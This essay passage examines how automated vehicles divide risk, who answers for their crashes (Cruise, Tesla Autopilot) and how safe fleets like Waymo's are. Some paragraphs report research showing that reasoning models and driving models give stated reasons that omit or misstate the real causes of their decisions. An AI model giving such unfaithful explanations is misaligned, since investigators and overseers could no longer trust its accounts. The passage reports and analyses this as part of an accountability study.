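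In 2022 the regulator made Tesla withdraw a function that broke an explicit rule, and the withdrawal applied to every owner at once. The regulator's public answer on Mad Max relied on the driver's duty to supervise. It can't give that answer for a driverless car, where nobody on board is driving and the company chooses the driving style. In 2025 Waymo made its robotaxis more assertive to fit in better with other traffic, and the change affected passengers and pedestrians who hadn't asked for it.

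A car that imitates human drivers can also pick up habits such as speeding, even if no one selects an assertive style. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that designers who build in such habits take over the legislator's job, because traffic laws have at least indirect democratic approval. The argument is sound even where the speeding is harmless, because a legislature could raise the limit openly and for everyone.

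### What the rules say about dividing risk

Most official rules limit how much risk a vehicle may create. Fewer deal with who bears it:

| Rule | How much risk | How risk is divided |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2020 (advice) | No more harm than conventional driving | No category of road user may become worse off |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Makers must set and meet safety targets | People outside may not rank below passengers, and personal features may not count |
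| UN Regulation 157 | Avoid collisions that a careful driver could avoid | Limits on swerving towards others |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Not in the Act's test |
| US federal vehicle law | No unreasonable risk | Not addressed |

The EU expert group, led by Jean-François Bonnefon, went furthest. The first of its 20 recommendations was that automated vehicles must reduce total harm without leaving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers worse off than with conventional driving. Another was that cars may have to behave differently around more vulnerable people to give them the same level of protection. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate precisely how cars behave in dilemmas. It considered a car's behaviour in a crash acceptable if it followed from the way the car always distributes risk, with the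 aim of safety and equality between road users.

These recommendations don't contain weights that an engineer could use. Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, take up the group's question of when a car may break traffic rules to reduce danger. They examine speeding and mounting the pavement, and conclude that existing rules don't suit automated vehicles but that special new rules would be inappropriate. They propose that governments define the ethical goal functions, the formulas that Gros and colleagues later tried to estimate from students' choices. Governments would then set the trade-off, leaving the engineering to companies.

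*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) discusses the "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas in Germany's 2021 act. It notes that the EU followed in August 2022 with Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation repeats the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics and adds that protecting people outside the vehicle must not have lower priority than protecting those inside. A knob with an egoistic setting would be hard to reconcile with that clause. The clause leaves open whether outsiders may have higher priority and how to compare one passenger with three pedestrians.

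The EU's AI Act adds little on this point. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) notes that the Act requires transparency, human oversight and accountable procedures but doesn't prescribe moral rules. Even those requirements apply to approved road vehicles only indirectly, through later vehicle regulations. National law is also still changing. Germany published an ordinance on remote driving in December 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

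UN Regulation 157 limits how a car may distribute risk in an emergency by forbidding it to swerve into someone who was not in danger. It has no comparable rule for how close a car may pass a cyclist on an ordinary trip. Hölzer expects the UN's rules for Level 2 assistance and Level 3 automation to shape later development, because makers can already get cars certified at those levels. If so, a rule written for motorway lane-keeping could become the model for city streets, where a person in the car's lane is much more likely to be on foot.

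Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety in Great Britain overall. A fleet could meet the second aim by saving many motorists while injuring more cyclists. The statement could rule that out, but the Act doesn't require it to. In a 2022 policy paper, the UK Government had wanted companies held accountable for ensuring that their systems perform in "a safe and ethical manner", and mentioned fairness alongside safety. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* similarly argues for considering legal and ethical questions as well as technical safety.

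In American law, federal rules traditionally cover vehicle equipment, while states regulate driving. Makers certify their own compliance with the federal rules. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall when it suspects an unreasonable risk to safety, as it did over rolling stops. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. This enforces existing rules on driverless cars but doesn't settle how the cars should divide the risk that remains when they drive legally.

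### Writing rules for code

Even where a rule covers how to divide risk, a programmer may not be able to tell what it requires. Leon Sütfeld, Jamie Bronson and Lando Kirchmair argued this in a 2025 paper, which Hölzer recommends on the gap between the law and how cars choose trajectories. They worked through three traffic scenarios under German and EU rules, which they found incomplete and very vague. The rules are written for people, who can interpret a word like "safe" as they go, but a car needs numbers, and it has only partial information about its surroundings and probabilities of what will happen next. Somebody has to translate the words into numbers, and if regulators don't do it, manufacturers will. Sütfeld and his co-authors think that private companies should not make ethical decisions with such consequences for public safety.

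Regulation 157 lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, but this condition can be read in two ways. Suppose braking gives the passenger a risk of 0.02 and a cyclist a risk of 0.04, while swerving gives them 0.03 and 0.01. If "at least as safe" refers to the total risk, the car may swerve, because the total falls from 0.06 to 0.04. If it means at least as safe for each person, the car may not, because the passenger's risk rises. A manufacturer that chooses one reading is therefore deciding how to divide risk between the passenger and the cyclist.

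A rule that gives a number still leaves some choices open. German law requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town. If a car plans for 1.5 metres and its actual gap varies around that with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it will break the rule on about half its passes. To break it once in 1,000 passes, the car must plan for about 1.8 metres. Regulators who want a rule that can be programmed need to specify the acceptable failure rate as well as the distance.

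*According to Whose Morals?* raises the opposite worry, that a program could apply a moral rule too rigidly and ignore the circumstances. It also claims that moral preferences can't be translated into a formal specification. Geisslinger's planner shows that engineers can specify at least some of them, though people will disagree about the weights. Rigidity is a real risk, and Paulo and Kirchmair partly accept this concern. They want requirements precise enough to restrain companies' self-interest but with enough leeway for engineers to find good technical solutions. Regulators could provide both by setting the result a car must achieve and leaving its internal design to the maker.

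That approach also suits learned policies. Nobody can look up the trade-off such a policy makes, but a tester can measure it from the car's behavior. In a simulator, the tester puts the car behind a cyclist, keeps the risk of passing constant and lengthens the wait until the car passes. Suppose passing carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring the cyclist, and the car passes once the wait would exceed 20 seconds. It then treats one serious injury as equal to 200,000 seconds of delay, or about 56 hours. A regulator could set a minimum for that figure. Repeating the test with a risk to the passenger in place of the delay would show where the maker has, in effect, set the knob.

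A network may weigh harm differently from one scene to the next. Testers would therefore need many scenes, and would have to keep them secret so that makers couldn't train on them. If a car passes 3,000 randomly chosen scenes without breaking a rule, testers can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than about one in 1,000 scenes of that kind. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes another external check, which scores trajectories against people's reasons in everyday situations such as an empty intersection, where legality and comfort can conflict.

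A simulator that gives the car the cyclist's exact position will miss violations caused by poor perception. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of ways to build legal rules into driving systems, identifies the dependence of legal compliance on reliable perception of the road as a central difficulty. Tests therefore need raw sensor data as well as exact positions. They also need to be repeated after each software update, because retraining a network to improve one manoeuvre can change how it handles others.

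## Who answers for the harm

A car that has passed every regulator's test can still injure someone, and people will then ask who is responsible. The question has several meanings. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist at dusk because its network missed her against a low sun:

- People *cause* the injury if their actions helped bring it about. The engineers did, and so did the passenger who ordered the ride.
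- People are *blameworthy* if they did something wrong without a good excuse, such as releasing software that kept failing tests in low sun.
- People *owe compensation* if they have to pay for the injury. The law can require this of someone who did nothing wrong.
- People *owe an explanation* if the cyclist or the public can insist that they account for what happened.

### The responsibility gap

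Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. It is the operator if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't.
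3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience, so the manufacturer cannot predict or control a particular act.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. For some harmful acts, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the resulting gap in responsibility.

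The dog learns in the family's home, whereas engineers normally train a robotaxi's network before release and leave it unchanged until the next software update. This lets them test the version that will be on the road, which weakens step 3. But Matthias is right that engineers can find out what a network has learned only by testing it, and no set of tests covers every street.

The argument also requires too much foresight. The robotaxi company could have known that its network missed one cyclist in 1,000 at dusk, even though nobody there could have known that it would miss this cyclist on this evening. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out a particular error, but a company needs them to decide whether its cars should drive at dusk, and people can blame it for deciding badly. He concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer of lifts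 that learn might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Blame may require control and foresight, but compensation doesn't, and he mentions that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The remaining gap is in blame for harm that even a careful company could not have anticipated. Human driving has the same gap, for instance when a healthy driver faints without warning.

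### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider making users watch the road and intervene, and blaming them if they fail, but doubt that people could stay alert enough to do it. Cars in Germany averaged one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, so someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would have one about every 97 years on average, and less often in a safer car. If users have no real chance to prevent a crash, publicly blaming them for a death is a form of defamation. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene only as long as it reduces accidents.

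They would instead have all users share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on mileage. Users owe this money because they take part in a practice that endangers others, and paying it doesn't imply they did anything blameworthy. Manufacturers would keep some liability, to give them a reason to improve their cars and to cover cases where they knowingly sell a dangerous one.

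That incentive depends on whether the levy is common to all companies or set separately for each. Suppose two companies' cars each drive 500 million miles a year, and one fleet causes injuries costing $10 million while the other causes $40 million. A common levy would charge both companies' users 5 cents a mile. Separate levies would charge 2 cents and 8 cents, so the more dangerous company would lose customers unless it improved.

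Insurance pays the victim without establishing whether anyone did wrong. The philosopher John Danaher expects a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but cannot find a suitable target. That wish doesn't justify punishing an innocent person. But victims may also want to know whether the company was careless, and they can't learn that from a payment out of a common fund. The 2023 review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* suggests that blame may matter less than compensating victims and preventing similar accidents. Prevention still requires somebody to find out what went wrong.

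### The people behind the car

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that worries about a responsibility gap come from picturing the car as acting on its own. An automated car pursues goals and follows rules, but people set both, and they can stop the car or update it. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but the adult is responsible because the adult started the robbery and supervises it. He also argues that someone who chooses to use dangerous equipment is responsible for the harm it does, even if it runs on a random algorithm and its behavior is unpredictable.

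Nyholm would identify the responsible people by asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who broadly understands how it works. For a robotaxi, the answer is almost always the company. For a privately owned car that needs supervision, the answers are divided between the owner and the manufacturer. After a Google test car hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. When a man died in a Tesla on Autopilot the same year, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

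The bank robbery comparison is misleading in one respect, because engineers don't intend crashes the way the adult intends the robbery. Nyholm's questions identify who should explain the crash and perhaps pay for it. Whether those people are also to blame depends on what they knew and how carefully they acted. Nyholm accepts that there could be a real responsibility gap if people lost control of a machine completely.

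### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to prevent the responsibility gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present and has an effect, but isn't in control in the sense that matters for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

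Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and it must still do so if the facts were different. For example, one network was good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that stops for pedestrians only when it detects crosswalk markings might do well in most tests without tracking the reason for stopping, which is that a person is in the way.

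The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving.

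In a large company, one engineer may understand the network while an executive understands what the public is entitled to expect, so neither alone meets the tracing condition. The company could appoint one person to meet it, but that person would have to actually understand both and have the authority to stop a release. Otherwise the company would only have chosen someone to blame in advance, and that person would be in much the same position as the users in Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection.

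The conditions for meaningful human control also leave open whose reasons should prevail. Suryana and colleagues' plan-checking software applies the tracking condition, but its designers still have to choose the thresholds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

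In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise said the car drove on because its software had wrongly registered a side impact and was designed to pull over after some collisions instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

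The driver who fled and the robotaxi both helped cause the woman's injuries, but the robotaxi alone dragged her. The car also failed to track the most obvious reason to stay still, which was that somebody might be underneath. Whether the tracing condition was met depends on what Cruise's staff understood. Anyone who knew that the car could pull over with a person beneath it, and released the software anyway, is an obvious candidate for blame. If nobody knew, the condition was not met, but this doesn't excuse the company. It chose to make its cars move after collisions, so it had a duty to find out when moving would be dangerous.

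Regulators penalised Cruise for how it reported the crash. Its staff met officials the day after the crash and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself" and had not mentioned the dragging. Poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, on the grounds that its vehicles were unsafe and that it had misrepresented information about their safety.

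Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties concerned what Cruise had disclosed. It compensated the woman separately, in a settlement that press reports put at between $8 million and $12 million, and no court had to decide whether anyone was to blame for the dragging. Cruise knew about the dragging when it met the officials and identified the software fault within about five weeks, so the opacity of neural networks wasn't the obstacle to explaining what happened.

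### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. According to Claims Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road.

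Tesla said a distracted driver caused the crash and Autopilot had nothing to do with it. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed some of the claims but sent others to a jury. McGee had admitted that he wasn't driving safely. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports the judge's ruling that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. A claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers survived partly because information about the risks might be hard to find in the car's touchscreen owner's manual.

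In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). It set compensation at $129 million (Hoodline, 2026), of which Tesla's share is about $43 million. McGee had settled separately. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make driver inattention possible.

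The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. No decision had been reported by November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants the court to throw out the verdict and reject a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. Failing that, they ask the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. This would reduce the award only if the court used Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would give a limit of about $128 million, because three times the full $129 million is more than the jury awarded.

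Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That reason fails morally, because someone with a smaller share in causing a crash can still have behaved worse. McGee, the driver, made a mistake lasting seconds, while Tesla had years to consider how drivers would use Autopilot. The foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, matters more. If it is correct, Tesla might still owe compensation for a defective design but would not deserve punishment.

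The verdict assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, so it is only a partial guide to robotaxi crashes, where there is no driver to bear that share. Another road user might bear some of it. The company that runs the car is the natural candidate for the rest, since it has taken over the driver's task.

### Recordings and replays

Matthias describes a responsible person as someone who can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. A driving policy can't do that in the ordinary sense, but engineers can investigate why it acted as it did.

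The car's recorded data is the obvious place to start when deciding who answers for a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. A record of the pedals can thus show who was in control. Recordings also allowed investigators of the 2018 Uber crash to list every label the software gave Elaine Herzberg. An end-to-end network may produce no such labels, so the log would contain only what the sensors recorded and what the car did.

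Engineers can learn more by replaying the scene through the same software with one detail changed. Suppose a car failed to brake for a man pushing a bicycle at night, and replays gave these invented results:

| Scene | Does the car brake in time? |
|---|---|
| As recorded | No |
| Same scene in daylight | Yes |
| Same scene without the bicycle | Yes |

The failure occurred only when the darkness and the bicycle were both present. A company that blamed the darkness alone would be naming a real cause but omitting something it could fix. Replays of this kind also test the tracking condition, because they show how the car would have behaved if the facts had been different. However, an edited image may contain unnatural details that affect the network, and engineers can try only some of the possible changes. Replays also show which details mattered but not how the network came to depend on them.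 To learn that, engineers would have to examine the training data.

### Explanations in words

A statement like "I slowed down for the pedestrian" is easier for a victim or a court to understand, but it is evidence of the cause only if the stated reason influenced the vehicle's movement. The scores that Suryana and colleagues use meet this requirement because a low score triggers a new plan, but they explain only why the supervising software intervened. If the underlying planner were a neural network, its choice of path would still need explaining.

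Vision-language-action models such as Alpamayo-R1 generate explanations for their driving decisions, but training them to match those explanations to the car's movements doesn't ensure that the stated reasons are the actual causes. An explanation might cite a pedestrian as the reason for slowing when the car is slowing because of the brake lights ahead. The explanation would match the movement, yet the car might not slow for the same pedestrian if no vehicle were braking ahead.

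Song and colleagues tested this more directly in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They trained models to write out their reasoning before planning a trajectory, then removed different parts of the information. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. The written reasoning seems to have been largely a by-product in these models. Other training methods could connect the reasoning more closely to the planned trajectory, so developers need to repeat the test on each model.

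A model's written reasons can also omit a real cause of its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the experiment did not involve driving, but it shows why investigators should check a model's stated reason by replaying the scene with the cited factor removed.

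Such checks require the recordings and the exact software version, which the company usually holds. In the Florida case, Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

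## How safe a fleet must be

Courts and investigators deal with individual crashes, but somebody decides much earlier whether to put a whole fleet on the road, knowing that its cars will hurt some people. A limit on the risk of each trajectory is not enough to make that decision, because thousands of cars that all stay below the limit can still injure hundreds of people a year.

A common standard is that automated cars should be at least as safe as human drivers. The industry calls beating that standard "positive risk balance". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually define it by deaths per mile.

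### The case for deploying now

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people expect machines to be flawless but accept deaths caused by human drivers as part of travel. About 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day. Slotkin thinks this double standard leads to more deaths because it slows the adoption of safer cars. Waymo makes a similar case, citing a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

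Suppose automated cars could take over driving that now kills 100 people a year in a region. Releasing cars that are 20% safer than human drivers would prevent 20 of those deaths each year. If makers instead waited five years, until the cars were 80% safer, 100 people would die whom the earlier release would have saved. After that, either plan would prevent 80 deaths a year.

This assumes that the cars improve on the same schedule either way. Experience on the road might speed up the improvement and so strengthen the case for early release. But if a scandal over an early crash took the cars off the road for two years once they were 80% safer, an extra 160 people would die, more than the early start had saved. The argument is much stronger for cars that are already far safer than human drivers.

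### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It includes injuries to people both inside and outside the Waymo car.

The human baseline comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police.

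On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers 3.77, a reduction of 82%. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The results for injury crashes vary by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
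| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes fell least and make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that automated vehicles rarely run into the other vehicle in such crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes reported by all operators from 2021 to 2024, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Jang found no sign in the data that abrupt braking by automated vehicles led to these crashes.

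The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, of which there were 64. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of reportable crashes was 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

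IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because federal rules don't require companies to report their mileage and other companies don't volunteer it. The evidence therefore supports a claim only about Waymo's cars, and other companies can't use it to support claims about their own.

Jang also objects that about half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, which has nobody inside to injure. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with automated cars, 44% when only occupied ones are counted, and 66% of those with human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in injury rates between automated cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

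By a rough calculation, if Waymo's injury rate rose in proportion to Jang's figures for occupied cars, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would be 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would lower the reduction to 59%. That figure is too pessimistic, since many human crashes do go unreported, but it would still be a large advantage.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older versions may not show how safe the current one is (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo combines data from all versions because smaller samples give less certain results. At Waymo's average crash rate, a version driven for 20 million miles would have about 13 injury crashes, compared with 75 for human drivers, which is enough to show an improvement. But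 human drivers would have only about four serious crashes over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model read them, and it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the separate contact data showed that it was.

### People who would otherwise have been safe

By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Most of the people hurt in those 183 crashes would not have been hurt by human drivers, because a different driver would have reached each junction at a different moment. These people can truthfully say that they would have been safe without the robotaxis.

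Her complaint is serious, but people on the longer list would have the same complaint against a regulator who kept the robotaxis off the road. The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't favour either side much, because the regulator permits somebody to drive in both cases. Before anyone knows who will be hurt, each person has reason to prefer the shorter list, as long as she is less likely to be on it than on the longer one. Anyone the robotaxis do hurt is still owed compensation, and more than compensation if the company was careless.

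### A lower total and a higher risk for some

That condition fails if a fleet lowers total deaths while putting one group in more danger. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine that total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. If 18 of every 100 people killed were originally pedestrians, pedestrian deaths would rise to 36 while deaths among everyone else would fall from 82 to 14.

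Koopman and Widen conclude that safety should mean meeting a set of constraints, and that reducing total harm is only one of them. A rule that no group may become worse off, like the one the EU's expert group recommended, is easy to defend. Other constraints are more debatable. For example, Koopman and Widen think a car that rolled through stop signs would still seem unreasonably risky even if this prevented rear-end crashes and improved safety overall. If the practice were forbidden in that case, some people would be injured for the sake of obeying the law.

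Waymo's results don't show the pattern that Koopman and Widen fear. Injury crashes fell by more than 80% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike. The cyclist figure rests on only nine crashes, but even twice as many would be far below the expected 65. The published categories don't separate children from adults, though, or identify road workers and emergency crews. Location can matter too. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

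### Which drivers to compare with

The average crash rate includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If, for illustration, drunk drivers caused 40% of deaths while driving 2% of the miles, sober drivers would have a death rate of 0.60 divided by 0.98, or 61% of the average. A fleet 20% safer than average would then be about 30% more dangerous than a sober driver. The real gap is probably smaller, since alcohol doesn't cause every crash it is involved in.

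The right comparison depends on the decision. A sober parent choosing between driving her children and ordering a robotaxi should compare the robotaxi's safety with that of her own driving. A regulator should compare the fleet with whatever it replaces, including some drunk driving. If Waymo's 82% reduction is roughly right, its cars would pass both tests in this example, but a fleet only slightly better than average might pass neither.

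Newer cars are another demanding comparison because they have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest human-driven models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be an even more relevant comparison, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data.

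Some robotaxi passengers would not otherwise have travelled by car. Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis may draw people away from public transport, which is much safer than driving. By Waymo's figures, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride removes no human-driven miles, because the bus would have run anyway, so the trip adds to both traffic and the expected number of injury crashes.

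### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far would be enough. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than a benchmark, its record must be so clean that a fleet with the benchmark rate would match it at most 5% of the time:

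(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Average drivers would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of causing none. At the 2022 rate of 1.34 that Chen and colleagues give, the distance is 224 million miles.

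Waymo's 271 million miles are close to these figures, but this doesn't prove that its death rate is lower. The formula applies only to a record with no deaths, and by the same reasoning, a single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison is with city streets.

Measuring a death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. At that rate, 96 people would die over that distance. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would need more than 40 years, though its fleet is growing.

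In 2016, when Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's experience supports them, since it gathered most of its evidence while already carrying passengers. But companies also have evidence from before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, proposes asking how much the miles add to the confidence people already had. Suppose earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and the only alternative is that the two rates are equal. After 100 million miles without a death, that confidence should rise to 96%.

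The starting figure is the weakness because it depends largely on the company's own tests. Waymo, for example, simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is better evidence because it comes from real traffic. But a rare fault could kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

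### Construction zones and the freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). On 11 November, the state's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

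Waymo had already restricted its freeway service and made corrections after similar incidents in May. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. After the November ban, it paused them in its other markets too. The company says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

A crash rate doesn't measure this kind of danger. When a car drives through a closure without hitting anyone, it adds miles but no crashes, so its record improves. If a fleet did this 20 times a year, with a 1% chance of killing a worker each time, it would have an 82% chance of getting through the year without a death. The workers have no say in the risk and get nothing from the ride. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes isn't evidence about freeway driving.

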